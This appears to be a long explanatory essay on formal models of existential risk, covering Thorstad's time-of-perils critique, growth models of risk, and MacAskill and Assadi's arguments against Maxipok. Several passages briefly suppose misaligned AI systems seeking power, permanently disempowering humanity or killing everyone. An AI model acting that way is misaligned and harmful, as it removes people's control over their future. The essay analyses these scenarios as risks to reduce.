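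| Urn of inventions | Civilisation, perhaps recoverably | Continues with each draw | A single discovery combined with weak policing and governance | Past inventions, which humanity survived | Cheap biological weapons, first-strike technologies |

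## Models of a temporary dangerous period

The precipice metaphor implies that humanity can get past the danger, but Bostrom's urn metaphor does not. This difference matters because how much humanity gains by surviving this century depends on what comes next. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) used a simple model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that, on most assumptions, people who think existential risk is very high have no more reason to work on it than people who think it is low, and often have less. He published the argument in a philosophy journal the following year, in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), adding that pessimists could avoid this conclusion if the danger will soon pass.

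He challenges a pair of beliefs that usually go together. One is that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%. The other is that the best ways of reducing it are astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. He doesn't dispute the ethics. He counts future lives in full, adds up their value and multiplies by probabilities, as Bostrom does.

### If the danger never ends

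Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe. Suppose also that any such catastrophe is extinction, so nothing of value comes afterwards. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the first century has an expected value of (1 − r)v, the second (1 − r)²v, and so on forever.

There is a shortcut for adding up this endless series. Call the total F. With probability 1 − r humanity survives this century, which yields v, and then faces a future exactly like the one it started with, worth F again. So

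F = (1 − r)(v + F), which gives F = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. Survival is worth v + F, which simplifies to v/r. Therefore

gain = fr × v/r = fv

Because r cancels, the gain does not depend on the level of risk. A 10% cut in a risk of 20% removes two percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries. A 10% cut in a risk of 2% removes only 0.2 percentage points but protects a future worth fifty centuries. The gain is 0.1v in both cases. When the risk is higher, the same percentage cut removes more of it, but the future being protected is worth less because the same risk recurs in every later century.

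If a billion people live in each century, as in Bostrom's best-known calculation, a tenth of v is still a hundred million lives. But no real project cuts existential risk by a tenth, and for small reductions the model gives much lower values than Bostrom did. He valued a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point at 10^8 lives only because he assumed a future of a billion years. At a constant risk of 20% per century, survival is worth five centuries, or five billion lives, so the same reduction is worth 50 lives. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies three errors he thinks are common in estimates of the value of reducing existential risk, and argues that correcting them could lower the estimates enough to threaten the case for such work.

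### Attempts to rescue the high value

The fraction f may be the wrong thing to hold fixed. Halving a risk of 20% could be much harder than halving a risk of 2%, so perhaps one should compare equal numbers of percentage points. But that makes things worse for the pessimist. If f now stands for an absolute reduction, the gain is fv/r, which shrinks as r grows. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 0.2%, a hundred times as much. (Percentage points are probably cheaper to remove when there are more of them, so the relative measure may be the fairer of the two.)

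Later centuries could also be worth more than this one if more people live longer and better lives. Thorstad models value as growing linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth 10v, or quadratically, so that it is worth 100v. By the same derivation, survival is worth v/r² under linear growth and v(2 − r)/r³ under quadratic growth. Multiplying each by fr gives gains of fv/r and fv(2 − r)/r². He adds cubic growth in an appendix, for a civilisation that spreads through space at a steady speed in every direction. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk.

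| Growth in the value of a century | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth gives everyone more reason to reduce the risk, but the increase is far larger for optimists. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% has about ten thousand times as much reason to reduce it as someone who puts it at 20%.

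The exception is exponential growth. If each century is worth at least 25% more than the last, the expected total is infinite even with a 20% risk per century, and pessimism about risk no longer matters. Growth of less than a quarter of one percent a year is enough for this. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially for ever. Income per head, rising at 2.1% a year from $12,000 today, would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. And a person who is a million times richer does not have a life a million times better. This reply seems right about endless growth, but it is less convincing against growth that lasts several centuries and then stops, which could still multiply v considerably before the risk offset the gains.

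What if people could lower the risk in every future century at once? A future at risk r is worth v/r − v, so cutting every century's risk to (1 − f)r adds

v/((1 − f)r) − v/r = (v/r) × f/(1 − f)

With r at 20%, a permanent 10% cut in risk is worth five-ninths of v, and even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v. The gain grows without limit as the cut f approaches 100%, but nobody has proposed a way to abolish existential risk permanently. Abolishing it for the next N centuries is worth exactly Nv, so a treaty that brought complete safety for 300 years and then collapsed would be worth 3v.

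### If the danger passes

Now let the risk be r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drop permanently to a much lower post-peril risk, s. The risk is constant after the drop, so the earlier formula gives the value of the safe future as V(safe) = v(1 − s)/s.

A cut of f this century raises the chance of surviving it by fr. Humanity must then get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N−1). Multiplying the two gives the added chance of reaching safety, and multiplying again by what safety is worth gives

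r(1 − r)^(N−1) · f · V(safe)

The value humanity enjoys during the dangerous centuries adds a further gain of fv[1 − (1 − r)^N], but this is always less than fv, so any astronomical value has to come from the first term.

Take r = 20%, f = 10% and a danger that lasts two centuries. The added chance of reaching safety is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 1.6%. If post-peril risk is 0.1% per century, V(safe) is 999v and the gain is about 16v. At a post-peril risk of 0.01% it is about 160v. (The accepted manuscript of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for the 0.1% case in its prose, but its own table and formula give 16.)

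| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The time of perils hypothesis supports giving very high priority to reducing existential risk only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. To show why the danger must be short, Thorstad imagines a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, she should put everything into surviving. But if it lasts for a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she should enjoy the time she has.

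If the time of perils is short, a higher estimate of the risk can strengthen the case for reducing it, as most people expect. The expression r(1 − r)^(N−1) rises with r until r reaches 1/N, then falls. If the danger lasts two centuries, raising the estimate strengthens the case up to a risk of 50% per century. If it lasts ten centuries, raising the estimate above 10% weakens the case. Two people who agree that this century's risk is 20% can therefore disagree about whether a higher figure would strengthen the case, if one expects the danger to end in 2200 and the other in 3000.

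Lasting for Bostrom's billion years would also require reducing natural risks. A billion years is ten million centuries, so to survive that long on average, humanity would need a post-peril risk of about one in ten million per century. With two dangerous centuries, the 10% cut would then be worth 160,000v. But Ord estimates the risk from natural hazards alone at about one in 10,000 per century. If people removed every danger of their own making but did nothing about asteroids and supervolcanoes, the cut would be worth only about 160v, as in the bottom row of the table.

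The model also bears on which work to support. In the two-century example, a 10% cut in post-peril risk is worth more than four times as much as a 10% cut in this century's risk, because it lengthens the whole safe future. Ending the danger one century sooner is worth as much as eliminating this century's risk. A funder who believes in the time of perils therefore has reason to look beyond the immediate hazards and support work that would bring safety sooner and make it last, which is close to what Ord means by existential security. These projects may be much harder, however, and the model does not account for cost.

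### Will growing wisdom bring the risk down?

Risk has to fall two-hundredfold to go from 20% to 0.1% per century. Pessimists usually say risk is high because people have invented such destructive technologies. People will presumably invent more powerful ones, so the obvious guess is that risk will rise, and something has to reverse that trend for risk to fall.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad objects that neither explains much about what this wisdom is, why it should grow so quickly or how it would make the world safe. Bostrom once wrote that an optimist could expect a rise in humanity's "sanity level", with less prejudice and more attention to remote probabilities. That may be right, but these trends are gradual and familiar, and a two-hundredfold drop in risk needs a stronger cause.

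Ord's version is more ambitious. He treats humanity as a single agent that could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people changed little. Thorstad examines both virtues. A country with 5% of the world's population bears about a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, so merging it into a united humanity would multiply its stake in prevention by twenty at most, which is a real improvement but still well short of what is needed. As for patience, governments have set up citizens' assemblies and commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably vote out a government much more patient than they were.

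The argument about unity considers only how much each country would care about prevention. Countries that no longer feared each other would also have less reason to build dangerous weapons. But even removing the tenth of existential risk that Ord attributes to great-power war would fall far short of a two-hundredfold reduction, and nobody has described in any detail how wisdom would end the danger, which is Thorstad's main complaint.

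### Will richer societies buy safety?

As a country gets richer, its pollution may first rise and then fall, because people who already have plenty care more about clean air and less about buying more things. Economists call this pattern an environmental Kuznets curve. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk could follow the same path.

In his model, some workers and scientists produce consumption goods, C, and others produce safety, H, which covers everything from secure laboratories to locks on nuclear weapons. The hazard rate δ, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, is

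δ = k · C^ε · H^(−β)

where k is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk and β how strongly safety lowers it. If society always devotes the same share of its people to safety, the larger exponent wins. Risk fades to nothing when β is larger and grows without limit when ε is. But a society that is getting richer has reason to change the shares. Another unit of consumption adds less and less to people's lives, while the lives themselves become more worth protecting, so more people move into safety work. If ε is only moderately larger than β, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. This happens even if people care little about the distant future. If ε is much larger and research keeps getting harder, no allocation can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

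Thorstad thinks *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020), a working paper, makes one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has several objections to it. Few pessimists believe that consumption drives most of the risk. They worry about engineered pathogens and hostile AI, which come from advances in technology, and the model treats technology differently from consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous. A system that can push asteroids away from the Earth can also push them towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks people should not develop one for now. Finally, the model assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, but real countries would rather leave prevention to others, since each pays the full cost of its own efforts and gets only a fraction of the benefit.

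A later version answers the complaint about consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let the level of technology, A, raise the risk directly. People can consume as much as A allows, or consume only a share x of it and give up the rest for safety:

C = A · x and δ = k · A^α · x^β

In the model, people sacrifice nothing for safety while they are poor, and risk rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, they begin to make sacrifices, and risk starts to fall. In a simulation with typical macroeconomic values and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, risk peaks around 2050 at just under 0.2% a year and then falls by roughly a third each century. Counting from today, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself in this simulation.

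Risk declines gradually in this model, whereas in Thorstad's it drops suddenly. On these numbers, risk would take about twelve centuries to fall from its peak to 0.1% per century. Humanity would probably survive even this long a time of perils, because the later centuries of the decline are much safer than the early ones. Counting dangerous centuries is a reasonable way to judge humanity's chances only if they are all equally dangerous. In general, the chance of survival depends on the total risk over the whole period.

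The result depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise consumption stays so attractive that even the best policy never lowers risk fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, in line with several published estimates, but it is a little unsettling that a conclusion about human survival depends on a number economists estimate from such things as how people's working hours respond to wages. They also assume that β is greater than α, which means that whenever technology advances, people can make the world safer than before by holding consumption steady and spending the whole gain on safety. That assumption fails if some future invention has no affordable defence, which Thorstad's asteroid example suggests could happen.

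#### Whether to speed up

The growth models imply that slowing technology down can make humanity less likely to survive. If risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and humanity has to pass through every level to reach safety, then moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. In the simulation, a leap forward of ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping for good would be fatal, because the risk would never go away. A world sent back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

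This reasoning applies to state risk. With transition risk, going faster may bring the same draws from the urn closer together without changing the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed can raise or lower this kind of risk. A newer version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They stress that this is not an argument against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from making regulation strict sooner.

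Their reply is weakest on real governments. They accept that bad policy could shrink or reverse their result. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable regardless of how fast technology advances, and speeding up technology takes humanity from a reasonable chance of survival to none. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, also argued that a state that fears conquest will pay for dangerous weapons however rich it is, so wealth alone may not make it cautious. This seems to me the most serious problem for the optimistic curve, since rival powers are likely to want the technologies at the top of Ord's list.

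Other models with similar ingredients produce the opposite curve. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI runs the world and does nothing about existential risk. The hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady exponential growth makes the risk rise linearly, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but it can't establish whether the real world is closer to one where rich societies buy safety or one where nobody does.

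The evidence about how societies behave as they get richer is mixed. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the data seem to fit models in which people gradually put safety ahead of growth. On the other hand, Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending only about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much larger, because it should include the cost of regulation and of work against ordinary disasters that also guards against extreme ones. Even so, a general preference for safer cars and cleaner air is only indirect evidence of how people would respond to threats that have never happened.

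### Will settling space end the danger?

Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring, and Elon Musk has given survival as a main reason for going to Mars. Settling a second planet would help protect humanity from asteroids, which are very unlikely to hit both planets in quick succession. Thorstad accepts this but points out that natural hazards make up a tiny part of the pessimist's estimate of total risk. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth is unlikely to be stopped by a few colonists on Mars, and people who could release a pandemic on one planet could probably spread it to another.

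Distance would help more if people lived around many stars, since a disaster that can't travel faster than light might give other settlements years of warning. But settlement on that scale is many millennia away, too late to reduce the risk during a short time of perils. Some writers think expansion would add to the danger by creating new military rivalries.

Space settlement seems more useful for keeping humanity safe after the time of perils than for getting humanity through it. Once people had dealt with the dangers they create, natural hazards would limit how long humanity could expect to last, and settlements beyond Earth would extend that time. Someone who believes in the time of perils therefore has some reason to want settlements eventually, but very little reason to fund them before work on pathogens or AI.

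### Will aligned AI end it?

Thorstad sets aside one argument, that a sufficiently capable AI with goals that match human ones might take charge of existential risk and manage it better than people ever could. He says in a footnote that the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in the same paper. In the version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, he therefore claims only that the arguments for a time of perils that don't appeal to AI are too weak. This is a large exception, because many people who believe in the time of perils expect AI to end it.

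David Bernard, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, took up the case Thorstad had set aside. He split it into 18 premises, and the first five come from a report by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power.

| What has to be true | Premises |
|---|---|
| Risk is high now | People can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically; they have strong incentives to deploy it; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned systems get deployed and seek power; some of these permanently disempower humanity; other threats are serious but don't destroy humanity first |
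| Aligned AI brings risk down and keeps it down | It can deal with the other existential risks; it can stop misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; bad actors never control it; no unforeseen threat gets past it |
| The future is big and good | AI helps to create a great deal of value; human lives are good; animal lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and their lives are not too bad; humanity does not meet aliens |
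| Morality gives that future great weight | Value adds up across lives; future lives count for nearly as much as present ones |

Several of these conditions are harder to satisfy than they look. An AI that reduced the risk of war or engineered disease to almost nothing might need more surveillance than people would accept. An AI that faithfully did what its owners wanted would be dangerous if the wrong people owned it. AI could also make humanity much richer without making it much safer.

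If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 0.0004%. At 75% each it would be about 0.6%, and at 90% about 15%. Rethink Priorities presents its own figures of this kind only as illustrations, which is sensible because some premises may be unnecessary and many are correlated. For example, an AI able to handle every other existential risk could probably handle a misaligned rival as well. Five premises with a 75% chance each have a joint probability of 24% if they are independent, but 75% if they are either all true or all false. Anyone can make a claim look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and treating the steps as independent. Bernard still thinks it reasonable to give this version of the time of perils a low probability, and mentions figures below 1%.

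### Why a low probability may not settle the matter

Someone who maximises expected value can act on the time of perils hypothesis without believing it. In the earlier example, with a risk of 20%, a 10% cut and two dangerous centuries, the cut is worth 0.1v if the danger never ends. If the danger ends and post-peril risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160v, so a probability of just 1% contributes 1.6v, sixteen times as much. If humanity would go on to last a billion years on average, the cut is worth 160,000v, and even a probability of 0.0004% contributes about 0.6v. At a post-peril risk of 0.1%, a probability that small contributes practically nothing. The argument over priorities therefore depends at least as much on how low the post-peril risk would be as on how likely the danger is to end.

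The calculation can also go wrong in its premises about value. If AI turns out to be unable to prevent engineered pandemics, the long future never arrives. But if it arrives and contains vast numbers of suffering animals or exploited digital minds, survival may have been a disaster, and the calculation has to subtract that harm. A 1% chance of a future worth 160,000v and a 1% chance of one worth minus 160,000v cancel out. People who rely on small probabilities of enormous good also have to consider small probabilities of enormous harm, and explain why the good should outweigh the harm.

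Some would refuse the gamble even if the balance were clearly favourable. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always ranks a tiny chance of a sufficiently huge gain above a certain, moderate one. Rethink Priorities notes that rules that give more weight to avoiding risk, or less to very small probabilities, are much less sensitive to the time of perils. Under such a rule, a funder who gave the AI version a probability of one in 100,000 could reasonably ignore it and judge work on AI or pandemics by its benefits to people over the next few generations. Thorstad allows that some of this work may be cost-effective enough to be justified by those benefits alone.

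## Models that divide futures into success and failure

Thorstad's model has a variable for how long humanity lasts but none for how well it uses the time. The concept of existential risk involves a similar simplification, dividing futures into those in which humanity keeps its potential and those in which humanity permanently loses most of it. Bostrom calls every future of the first kind an "OK outcome", and his rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of one.

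Maxipok ignores differences between OK outcomes, which does no harm if the differences are tiny. Suppose every future would be worth either less than 1% or more than 99% of the best possible value. Moving the future from the bottom group to the top would gain more than 98% of that value, while improving it within its group would gain less than 1%. But if futures could be worth anything from 0 to 100%, lasting improvements could matter as much as improving the chance of survival. For example, raising a future from 40% to 50% would be worth as much as removing a 20% risk of losing a future worth 50%.

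In an email that Beckstead (2013) published with *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Bostrom accepted that the concept of existential risk becomes "a less useful tool for thinking about our choices" if plausible futures vary continuously in quality. He suspected that they mostly don't, because extinction is close to all-or-nothing and many sufficiently good civilisations might move towards the best path over time.

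### Earlier attempts to grade the future

"Astronomical waste" is Bostrom's name for the value lost through delay in developing technology and settling space. He argued that delay loses far less value than never doing either, so preventing existential catastrophes should come first. Beckstead agreed that the size of the future makes shaping it well very important, but he saw no proof that preventing catastrophes is the best way to do so. He proposed looking at trajectory changes in general. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as the extreme case of these, though the term now usually excludes it.

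Beckstead's examples come from ordinary history. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have a little later, so Edison only sped things up. The United States Constitution could easily have been different, and it is now hard to amend. Beckstead thought that such effects are hard to predict, and that this favours broad work such as improving education, science and political systems over plans aimed at one hazard. Bostrom replied that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be correct, until all that remains is "do what is best", which is no use to anyone. He added that Maxipok doesn't favour narrow plans over broad ones.

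In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the future's expected value. They called the opposite, an event that makes expected value much higher, an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. For example, if a world tyranny had one chance in ten of ever falling, its fall would multiply the future's expected value by about ten. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. The idea gives people something to work towards as well as something to avoid, but it covers only drastic events, so a reform that made the whole future 5% better would not qualify.

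MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025, separate the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. Multiplying the two gives the expected value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and would then achieve 25% of the best possible value. Removing all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, twelve times as much. In this model the lower factor is always the larger problem, so survival would be the larger problem if its chance were below 25%. This compares only the size of the two problems, and the larger one may also be much harder to solve.

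### Splitting an action's impact in two

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, turned these doubts into a direct argument against Maxipok. They start by separating two ways in which an action can improve the future. Count the future after an existential catastrophe as worth zero. For an action x, let

- Px be the probability that no existential catastrophe occurs if someone takes the action;
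- Kx be the expected value of the future if someone takes it and no catastrophe occurs;
- Pb and Kb be the same two quantities for a baseline, b, in which the person wastes the time or money.

The action's overall impact is PxKx − PbKb. Adding and subtracting PxKb gives

impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term, existential impact, comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Under their precise version of Maxipok, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on existential impact alone. "Near-best" could mean 90% of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" could mean 88%.

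Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make an increased level of authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Take the status quo as the baseline and set Kb at 1. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95, so

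impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Someone following Maxipok would choose the world government and make the future worse. Given the loss it would cause, the government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

The example counts only this century's risk, which matters a good deal. Suppose that terrorists would otherwise pose a 1% risk in every century, and that other dangers add 0.1% per century with or without the government. By the constant-risk formula in Thorstad's model, the future is then worth about 90 times as much as the present century without the government and about 949 times as much with it, even after the 5% loss. A small permanent loss can be worth accepting if it ends a danger that would otherwise recur. The case against Maxipok is strongest when the danger is brief or people could end it in a way that sacrifices less.

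### Why futures might fall into two groups

Defending Maxipok in its precise form requires arguing that possible futures lie close to zero in value or close to some very high value, with little in between, and that nothing anyone does can move them out of these two groups. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

#### Convergence

Perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the best possible value would eventually achieve 90%, just as an object close enough to a planet ends up in orbit or on the ground. MacAskill and Assadi ask what would happen under a single immortal dictator. He might learn what is good and not care, or make sure he never heard moral arguments that he suspected would change his mind.

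Great wealth might lead people to spend mostly on doing good, even if argument hadn't persuaded them to. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. The first part levels off because she can only enjoy so much, while the second keeps rising steadily. Someone who owned a galaxy would have little left to gain from spending on herself, so even if she only weakly wanted to do good, she would spend nearly everything on it. But some selfish wants don't level off, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Moral wants can also be mistaken, so a very rich civilisation might use its galaxies to build temples to a god who doesn't exist.

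Tremlett (2025) hosted a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, where participants argued over whether people's moral views would converge. A user called OscarD thought that people would find it easier to condemn factory farming once almost nobody ate meat, and that very rational descendants might defer to each other's moral views instead of trusting their own intuitions. Tremlett worried that the ideologies most likely to win everyone over are those that demand exclusive loyalty and seek converts, traits that have little to do with whether an ideology is right. Agreement helps only if people agree on the right values and act on them, and MacAskill was sceptical that they would.

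#### An upper limit on value

The best possible future may not be much better than a good one. In one imagined future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Few people would give that up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. That reaction suggests that value levels off. In one such theory, the value of an outcome is f(w), where w is the sum of everyone's wellbeing and f always rises but never passes a ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough, almost any decent civilisation will come close to it.

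However, the ceiling has to be in a narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it but high enough that the present world isn't near it already. If the present world were, a long future would add little. A ceiling also means that what we should do today depends on how well things went in ancient societies or are going on other planets, which seems absurd. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of wellbeing, humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve. Over such a short distance the curve is almost straight, so people should act much as if there were no ceiling.

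The theory has even more trouble with suffering. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so badness has no obvious limit. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. If a happy society in our solar system is close to the upper limit on value, the worst future is more than 10^22 times as far below zero as the best is above it. A chance of just over one in 10^22 of the worst future would then make survival bad in expectation, and the best policy might be to bring about extinction, which is clearly not what defenders of Maxipok intended.

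MacAskill still sees some appeal in the idea that a future's value has an upper limit. At Tremlett's symposium, he said it seemed problematic to give up a good future for a 10% chance of a future twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. But he also thought that views on which extra value counts for less and less were really problematic, and he had no theory he was excited about.

#### The best uses of resources

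The third argument is that the best use of matter and energy may be vastly better than other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best product valorium. If pleasure is all that matters, for instance, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. On this view, a civilisation that made anything else would achieve almost none of the value it could have achieved by making valorium. Their precise version requires the other good uses to be worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as the best.

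Whether futures divide into success and failure depends on how civilisations are likely to use their resources. The worthlessness of nearly all possible arrangements of matter doesn't settle this, because nearly all of them also aren't cars, yet General Motors makes cars. The evidence on how civilisations are likely to use their resources is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next one, which suggests that experiences vary enormously in value. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so large increases in a stimulus feel much smaller, and pleasure may work the same way.

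A thought experiment gives a rough test of the factor of a thousand. Would you give up ten years as good as the best moments of your life for three days of the best experience possible, followed by a little under ten years that feel neither good nor bad overall? If not, you probably don't think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than the best you have had. That may only reflect a lack of imagination, since people didn't evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about whether the factor is that large.

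Even if the claim about valorium is true, it may not favour work on survival. Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker who took part in Tremlett's symposium, expects a civilisation that spreads through space to achieve only about 0.0001% of all possible value, because our descendants will probably prefer to make copies of themselves and other inefficient things. He therefore thinks that raising the probability of using 1% of the universe in the best way by one percentage point would be worth a hundred times as much as avoiding extinction. He admitted that his numbers weren't well grounded. On Bostrom's definition, though, a future that permanently misses nearly all its potential is an existential catastrophe, so John could accept Maxipok as Bostrom meant it while rejecting the priority on survival that most people associate with it.

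### Shared resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi have two further objections, which they think hold even if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. The first is that different groups may divide the future. If those who want to produce valorium control 30% of the stars and the others produce little of value, the future achieves about 30% of what it could have. A slightly different division would make it 29% or 31%. People can also split their own budgets between good causes and selfish ones, which gives results between success and failure.

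How much anyone can improve a surviving future depends on the number of groups. With two or three, it could matter enormously which has the largest share. With millions, good and bad choices might average out, leaving most surviving futures about equally good and hard to improve. A model with only two outcomes, extinction and an average future, would then be roughly right again.

The second objection is that nobody knows whether values converge, whether goodness has a ceiling or how good the best things are. Averaging a two-peaked distribution of futures with more spread-out ones gives a distribution no longer concentrated in two places. The two-peaked view could still dominate if much more is at stake when it is true, but MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Suppose we give extra weight to a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand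 times better than the rest. Another theory makes it a hundred thousand times better, and it is hard to be a hundred times more confident in the first theory than in the second. The second should then dominate, but a third theory with a factor of ten billion could displace it in the same way.

Uncertainty about how much good futures vary in quality weakens the case for work on survival less than it weakens strict Dichotomy. If survival would lead to a good future, reducing the risk of catastrophe is valuable whether or not good futures vary much, whereas improving their quality is valuable only if they do. A funder who sees a 50% chance that they do should assign such improvements roughly half the value she would if she were certain, then compare them with work on survival.

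### Whether smaller changes can last

Even if futures vary in quality, we might be unable to affect that quality for long. Wars end, dictators die and moral movements fade, but extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument supports only maximising the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives, which is a narrower rule than Maxipok. Anyone following that rule would no longer work on AI alignment, the highest priority on Ord's list, because an AI that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation of its own.

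They also doubt that only extinction has permanent effects. They think lock-in, in which values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent, is at least as likely as extinction this century. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can, might enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike a human official, it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and reload an old version to check that its goals had not changed. Space settlement could also lead to lock-in. Attacking another star system may be so difficult that whoever gets there first can hold it against a much stronger rival, in which case the first division of space might last for ever.

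Earlier and smaller events could affect either outcome. A dictator might secure power for only ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and have AGI before those run out. Whether the most powerful countries stay democratic over the next few decades could therefore matter for much longer than that. Backups may not preserve an institution perfectly, however. An AI enforcing a constitution would still have to apply it to situations its drafters never imagined, and what it learned might change how it understood the text.

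At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen worried that efforts to improve values and institutions were far more likely to fade than efforts to prevent extinction, unless a lock-in occurs. MacAskill considered lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

The largest estimates of the value of preventing extinction also depend on a kind of permanence, because they require the current period of high risk, or "time of perils", to end and the risk to stay low afterward. Many people expect aligned AI to end this period, but such an AI could easily lock in other features of the world too. Someone who thinks it would make humanity safe for millions of years has reason to care a great deal about what else it would preserve.

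The meaning of "extinction" caused confusion at the symposium, where the debate question defined it as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. MacAskill noted that under this definition most AI safety work would count as improving the future, not preventing extinction, since AI systems might outlive us. He put the chance of passing a point of no return for total extinction this century at perhaps 1–5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, put it at about 90% on the present course, partly because he doubted that an AI that replaced us would count as life or matter morally. Their estimates differ partly because they have different forecasts about AI and partly because they disagree about who would count as a survivor.

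### How much of Maxipok survives

Bostrom gave one defence of Maxipok in his 2013 email. A permanent lock-in to a radically worse state is an existential catastrophe, so people who follow Maxipok should already be working to prevent permanent tyranny. The disagreement is about lesser losses, like the 5% in the world-government example. Bostrom allowed that global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome might vary by degrees with them.

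A defender could also weaken Dichotomy to say that most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have. Maxipok would then cover most of what matters, with exceptions such as an even split of the galaxy between a good civilisation and an indifferent one. This version is easier to believe than the strict one, and the dictator and the temple-builders don't count against it, since both could easily waste more than nine-tenths of the future's value.

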